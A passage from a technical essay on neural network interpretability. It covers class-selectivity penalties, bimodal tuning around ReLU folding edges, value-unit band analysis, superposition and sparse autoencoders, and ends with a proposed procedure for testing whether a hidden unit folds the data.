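This also explains why a penalty on class selectivity need not reduce bimodal tuning. If we change h₂ in the XOR network to max(0, x + y − 0.1), its folding edge moves. Its activations are now 0 and 1.9 for "same" and 0.9 for both "different" inputs, so its class selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.03. Its preactivations for "same" are −0.1 and 1.9, still on opposite sides of zero and as far apart as before. The unit still folds the data, and 1.9h₁ − 2h₂ still separates the classes, with a value of 0 for "same" and 0.1 for "different". A network can therefore remove nearly all of a unit's class selectivity and keep both its bimodal tuning and the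 fold, though the margin shrinks.

The experiments by Leavitt and Morcos provide evidence that convolutional image classifiers do not need high class selectivity. They provide almost no evidence for or against Keup and Helias's prediction, because it concerns how responses vary within a class.

### The timing of the penalty

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of a penalty depends on when it begins. They trained ResNet-50, a larger residual network, on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers. It stayed high in the last group of layers, where, throughout training, silencing selective units did more damage than silencing random ones.

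A strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) in the early and intermediate layers lowered the network's accuracy when it was applied from the start of training. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost as high as without it. A fully trained network may therefore contain selective units that were useful only at the beginning of training.

The result does not contradict Leavitt and Morcos, because a mild penalty (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start of training. A strong penalty may disrupt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty to some other property would test this.

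Mixed selectivity may also matter more for learning than for the finished network. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses ReLU networks on tasks that depend on context, and concludes that they develop mixed selectivity because reusing units is the fastest solution to learn. If so, a penalty on mixed selectivity might slow training without lowering the final accuracy, so experiments should measure learning speed too. In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, ResNet18 normally took 35 epochs to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy, but up to 51 with moderate penalties or rewards on class selectivity.

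Specialised units can also be part of an efficient solution. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a number from inputs in 25 clusters, each with its own rule. About 16 percent of the active ReLU units specialised in one cluster, and about two thirds of these got most of their activation from that cluster. They prove that such networks can need far fewer examples than methods that learn a single low-dimensional representation for all clusters. But the proof compares different learning methods, so it does not show what would happen if the same network had to learn without specialised units.

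The evidence from language models is also divided. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) proposes inhibiting units that respond to a single feature, even in models already trained. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing this selectivity improved performance and another in which selectivity increased with model capacity. It concludes that the question "remains unsettled".

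### The missing penalty on bimodal tuning

A direct test of Keup and Helias's prediction would penalise bimodal tuning during training and compare networks at matched accuracy. A brief literature search found no such experiment, but it could have missed one. It found two penalties with similar names, but neither acts on the class histograms of hidden units. *Unimodal Distributions for Ordinal Regression* (2023) discourages multiple peaks in a network's output probabilities for ordered classes, such as ages. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016) uses a "bi-modal regularizer" to push the parameters that control which units to keep towards 0 or 1.

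The penalty would have to depend on the gap's position as well as its size. It could increase when a class has many preactivations well above zero and many well below it, but few in between. These distances would be measured relative to the preactivations' overall spread, so that a network could not reduce the penalty just by shrinking its weights. A second set of networks could be trained with an equally strong penalty on gaps that do not contain zero. If the first penalty did more harm, that would be evidence that gaps around zero are useful.

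Two small tasks could test whether the penalty works. With three clusters on a line and one hidden layer, some unit must have an A cluster on each side of zero, so a strong enough penalty should prevent the network from solving the task. With the four-dimensional egg, the penalty should do little harm, because five units with single-peaked histograms can separate the classes.

For realistic data, the most informative result might be the number of units needed to reach a given accuracy. A very wide random layer can separate classes with few bimodal units, so a penalised network might succeed by making many small, inefficient folds. If the penalised network needed many more units than an unpenalised one, bimodal tuning would be useful but not necessary. If it matched the unpenalised network at the same width and its units showed no gaps around zero, the claim that bimodal tuning must accompany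 separability would be wrong for that task.

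## Using mixed and bimodal tuning to interpret a trained network

The peaks in a hidden unit's histogram can help a researcher work out which inputs the unit distinguishes, but not how the rest of the network uses that distinction. Two units with identical histograms can have different roles.

### Bands in value unit networks

Researchers used peaks in activations to interpret networks 27 years before Keup and Helias made their prediction. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues trained a network of "value units" on logic problems. A value unit has a Gaussian activation function, so its activation is highest at one preactivation and falls off on both sides.

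The method has five steps, which Berkeley, in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, later described:

1. Train a network of value units.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record each hidden unit's activations.
3. Plot each unit's activations as dots along a line, shifting the dots up or down at random so that they do not overlap.
4. Look for bands, which are groups of dots with gaps between them.
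5. For each band, find the "definite features": input bits with the same value in every pattern, and pairs of bits that are always equal or always opposite.

The network received 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", and had to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid. It had ten hidden units. One of them, unit 8, had three bands that matched the three logical connectives in the data:

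| Patterns in band | Mean activation | Definite feature |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |

Most units were harder to label. Unit 3 had activations near zero for 456 patterns, which had no definite features. Another 86 patterns had a median activation of 0.99, and in all of them one letter of the first premise also appeared in the conclusion and the other in the second premise. Whether two letters match depends on both letters together, as in XOR, so this unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

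The bands also helped explain the network as a whole. All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" fell into the same band in each of the ten units. The definite features of these bands matched the textbook rule for these arguments, except for one condition about negation that the network did not need for the arguments in its training set.

Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, applied the method to a network with four hidden value units that had learned to classify 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms as edible or not. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 produced almost no activity in any hidden unit, so the network treated a mushroom as edible if it detected no sign of poison. The other 144 produced high activity in two units, which the network had to combine to recognise them. The edible class therefore had two levels of activation in each of those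 units. Because the second group is so small, the dip is only about 0.017, and a researcher who ranked units by their dip could overlook this part of the solution.

Two bands in a plot don't necessarily indicate bimodal tuning, because the plots combine all classes and each band may belong to a different class. The plots also usually show activations, which can hide a gap in the preactivations. For example, a value unit with activation exp(−z²) and preactivation z = x + y − 1 can solve XOR by itself. The two "same" inputs have preactivations of −1 and 1, but both have an activation of 0.37, while both "different" inputs have an activation of 1. The class "same" therefore has two peaks before the activation function and one band after it. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, a guide to this type of analysis, notes that the plots can show either quantity.

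Dawson and Medler report that bands were not typical of networks with the more common logistic activation function. A band with a clear boundary can also lack a simple meaning. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, trained a network to answer questions such as "Who is James's father?" about six families with the same family tree. One hidden unit had six bands, one for each family. In most of the other units, a single band could contain questions about people in several positions in the tree, and only the combination of bands across four units identified the right person.

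### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

People who interpret networks now more often call such units polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines these as neurons that respond to many unrelated features, and adds that neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity. The terms overlap but are not equivalent. A unit that responds only to red triangles has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but few people would call it polysemantic, because "red triangle" is a single description. Calling a unit polysemantic requires a human judgement that its features are unrelated, which mixed selectivity does not require once the variables are chosen.

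Superposition is a property of a layer rather than of a single unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an analysis of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the term for a layer with n dimensions that linearly represents many more than n features. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and some of these directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts a definition that requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover the value of each feature with little error.

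They give an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is zero when absent and positive when present, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. The decoder measures how far the activations extend along each of the three directions and applies a ReLU to each result.

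| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along the three directions | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder is exact if only one feature is present, because the ReLU removes the negative interference from the other directions. It underestimates both features when two occur together, and no decoder could distinguish all three features being present from none being present. Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are rarely present at the same time.

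Unit 1 responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic if the features are unrelated. But its selectivity is only linear. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0 + 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0, as it is for any weighted sum. So superposition in a layer is no evidence that its units have the nonlinear mixed selectivity that XOR requires.

Superposition requires at least one unit to respond to more than one feature. Two feature directions overlap if their inner product is not zero. The inner product is a sum with one term per unit, and that term is zero unless the unit responds to both features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting, since not every feature can have its own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

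Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a layer's activations can produce polysemantic units without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own unit, and we rotate the activations by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original units. A polysemantic unit therefore does not show that the layer was short of dimensions.

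### Why a histogram cannot identify the cause of mixing

A unit may mix variables because the network needs their combination or because the layer has too few dimensions to represent them separately, and either cause can produce the same histogram.

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 0 or 1, and a layer has to pass them on as a single number. Shi and colleagues analyse a code that stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer has two ReLU units, one with preactivation h and the other with −h:

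| Features present | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only f₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only f₂ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network has two outputs and each reads one of the ReLU units, it recovers both features except when they occur together. If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, these outputs explain about 95 percent of the variance in each feature. A linear readout of h could explain at most half. The features share h only because the layer can hold just one number.

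If the network instead has one output that adds the two units, it computes XOR. The units mix the features because the answer depends on the combination of features.

In both networks, the histogram of h for inputs with exactly one feature has peaks at −1 and 1, and h is 0 for all other inputs. Keup and Helias predict this pattern for a folding unit. The networks differ only in the unit's outgoing weights, so their histograms must be identical.

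Units can also mix features for both reasons at once. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for detecting every pair of features that occur together. Each ReLU unit receives a random selection of the features with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active if at least two of its features are present. To detect a particular pair, a readout averages all the units that receive both features. If only those two features are present, each of these units has an activation of 1. If one of the two is present with a third feature instead, only the units that also receive the third feature are active. When each unit receives 10 percent of the features, the average is then about 0.1. The units combine features because the task requires it, and each one helps detect many unrelated pairs because there can be far fewer units than pairs.

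What a network learns also depends on its training objective. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained to minimise squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the objective instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all the features imperfectly. Each feature then used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Both networks had the same task and number of units, so a shortage of units does not by itself determine how many features each unit serves.

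Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They can result from the random initial weights or, as in the earlier comparison of pure and mixed codes, from the range of the inputs.

### Activation distributions in language models

Language models have many possible features and no fixed list of classes, which makes single units harder to interpret. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, which trains linear probes on only a few units at a time, to test whether a feature can be read from a handful of units or is spread over many. But a probe on one unit can only apply a single threshold, so it may miss units with bimodal tuning. In the XOR network, the best threshold on the preactivation of h₂ classifies only three of the four inputs correctly, although h₂ provides the fold that the solution needs.

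Gurnee and colleagues (2024) studied "universal neurons", which recur in language models trained from different random starting weights. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the earlier finding that activations have roughly Gaussian distributions. The 2025 paper examines the distributions separately for each concept, such as sports or business news, in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

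To find polysemantic neurons, one study listed the 30 percent of units with the highest activations for each concept and compared the lists. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for random lists. This overlap may overstate how many units are polysemantic, because a unit whose activation is always high appears on every list.

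Within each concept, most units in Llama had roughly Gaussian activations. In the units that responded most strongly, different concepts often had distinct activation ranges with limited overlap. Such units have one peak per concept, each at a different activation level, so they are polysemantic without being bimodal.

However, the test for Gaussian distributions could have missed bimodal units. Haider and colleagues accepted a distribution if its cumulative curve stayed within 0.1 of the cumulative curve of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Two equal Gaussian groups 3.8 standard deviations apart would pass with a distance of 0.09, even though their histogram dips to a third of its peak height in the middle. The average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is better evidence that such units are uncommon. It ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 across data sets, compared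 with 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for the two groups. It does not rule out small second groups, because splitting off less than about 21 percent of a class raises the kurtosis instead of lowering it.

These measurements also do not test Keup and Helias's prediction about gaps at zero, because the "neurons" in the study are components of the hidden state that one layer passes to the next. No ReLU acts on these components individually before the next layer computes its weighted sums, so zero is not a folding edge.

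Haider and colleagues used the separate ranges to remove a concept from a model. They changed a unit only when its activation fell within a certain number of standard deviations of the concept's mean. Compared with silencing the whole unit, this reduced damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama. The method relies on each concept's activations having one peak. In the example with three clusters on a line, class A has equal groups at −2 and 2, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 2. A range of one standard deviation around the mean runs from −2 to 2 and includes all of class B. For a bimodal unit, each group would need its own range.

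### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features that do not line up with individual units. They re-express a layer's activations x as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give the standard form:

latents: f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

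Here σ is a nonlinear function that makes the latents zero or positive. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ and limits how many latents can be active at once. Each column of W₂ gives one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder for three features in two dimensions works the same way. Its three decoded values are the latents, and multiplying each by its feature's direction and adding the results reconstructs the activations exactly if only one feature is present.

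Ideally, each latent would be active for a small and recognisable set of inputs. In practice, many are dense: Sun and colleagues use this term for latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. They tested whether dense latents are just an artefact of training the autoencoder:

1. They trained an autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents.
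2. They removed the directions of these latents from the layer's activations.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on what remained.

The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the language model's own activations.

Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs two to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways, just as the earlier example needed both ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This can hide bimodal tuning. If a class has one group of inputs on each side of zero along some direction, the autoencoder may assign the groups to different latents. Each latent then appears to have its own meaning, and the researcher has to compare the pair to notice that both groups belong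 to one class.

Sun and colleagues interpreted several kinds of dense latent. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words with a particular first letter. Removing still others changed how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were, so the model uses at least some of these latents' directions.

Another kind of dense latent seems to change its meaning with the context. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and used another language model to judge which of the two ideas the resulting text was closer to. The answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases with examples from the same context, and in 53 to 80 percent with examples from other contexts. A histogram that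 pools many contexts would combine several meanings of the same direction.

Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect solution to polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders can split one feature of a network into several latents. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent with a convincing description may therefore not correspond to anything the network uses in its computation.

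### Units, directions and groups of units

Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than individual neurons, and most of the methods they review estimate these directions. Others approximate what part of a layer computes or split the trained weights into components. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) uses the state of a whole population of units. One version of its method clusters each unit's activations and describes the network's state as a sequence of cluster labels, much like the band patterns in value unit networks.

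Single units are still the right things to examine when studying folding, because a ReLU acts on each unit's preactivation separately. The folding edges therefore depend on the units' own weights and biases, and rotating the preactivations would move the edges. In parts of a network where no function acts on each unit separately, such as the hidden states that Haider and colleagues studied, individual units have no special role in folding.

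Shi and colleagues also distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. The layer contains some information about the feature.
2. A given type of decoder can recover its value accurately.
3. The method has found the feature's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
5. Changing the feature changes behaviour in the expected way.
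6. The explanation predicts the results of new interventions.

On its own, a class histogram supports only the lowest level. Even accurate decoding does not show that a network uses a feature. Hänni and colleagues found that in some random networks, which have learned nothing, a linear readout can detect every pair of features that occur together.

### A procedure for reading one unit

The following procedure tests whether a ReLU unit folds the data to help separate two classes. It combines checks from earlier studies with lessons from the small examples. No published study appears to have validated the whole procedure.

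1. Choose the classes before looking at any histogram, starting with those the network has to distinguish. This rules out peaks found by trying many different labels. Known subgroups should have labels too, because two peaks may only reflect two subclasses. In language, it helps to separate word forms from meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares activations for different senses of words such as "bank". A unit that responds to both riverbanks and financial banks may look polysemantic, although it only detects the word.

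2. Collect the unit's preactivations for many inputs from each class. Using preactivations ensures that the ReLU has not hidden part of the histogram. A large sample makes chance gaps less likely and lowers the minimum dip, to 0.001 for 500 distinct values.

3. Repeat the measurement in untrained networks with the same architecture, using several sets of random weights. If their units have similar gaps, the data are enough to explain them. To check whether any training would produce them, it helps to add a second control network, trained on a linearly separable task with the same inputs.

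4. Compute the dip for each class and compare it with the dips of the control networks. This replaces a judgement by eye, and samples of the same size from single-peaked distributions show how large a dip chance alone would produce. A small dip should not exclude a unit, as the mushroom network shows.

5. Locate the gap relative to zero, and check which other classes lie there. If zero is outside the gap, the unit does not fold the class between its two groups. If zero is inside the gap but no other class is nearby, the unit may be a gate that switches off in one context.

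6. Silence the unit, using both zero and its average activation, and then refit the readout. If accuracy stays the same, the unit is unnecessary or has a backup. If it falls, the network relies on the unit, but not necessarily on the fold.

7. Examine the outgoing weights. If they are close to zero, the unit cannot matter much, whatever its histogram looks like. Otherwise, the weights show whether the network combines the unit with others to compute one answer or uses it to recover a separate feature. In a deep network, this means following the unit's effect through the later layers, because the next layer is not yet the output.

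A researcher can test the fold more directly than by silencing the unit if they replace its ReLU with the identity function, which passes negative preactivations unchanged. This removes the fold and keeps the information. The table shows the effect on the XOR network and on the two networks that use h = f₁ − f₂, with a threshold of 0.5 for each output.

| Unit | Peaks for one class | Zero inside the gap? | Effect of replacing the ReLU |
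|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network, h₂ | −1 and 1 | Yes | One of four answers becomes wrong |
| XOR network, h₁ | 0 and 2 | No | None |
| ReLU(h), one output adds both units | −1 and 1 | Yes | One of four answers becomes wrong |
| ReLU(h), separate outputs | −1 and 1 | Yes | No answer changes |

Silencing h₁ did more damage than silencing h₂, but replacing the ReLU affects only h₂, the unit that folds the data. Replacing the ReLU also distinguishes the two networks whose histograms are identical. With separate outputs, it changes the output for f₁ from 0 to −1 when only f₂ is present. The answer stays the same because −1 is still below the threshold, but the change would be an error if the exact value mattered.

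In a large network, the replacement could send the next layer negative values that it never received during training, so any disruption might be unrelated to folding. A researcher could limit this problem by refitting the readout, or by applying the same change to control units that have similar preactivations and outgoing weights but no other class in the gap.

Networks with known folds would be a good test of the whole procedure. For example, researchers could build the pair detector for playing cards into a larger network, train the remaining weights, and have someone who does not know which units they built look for the folds. Counting the missed units and false alarms would show how far to trust the procedure on a network whose folds are unknown.
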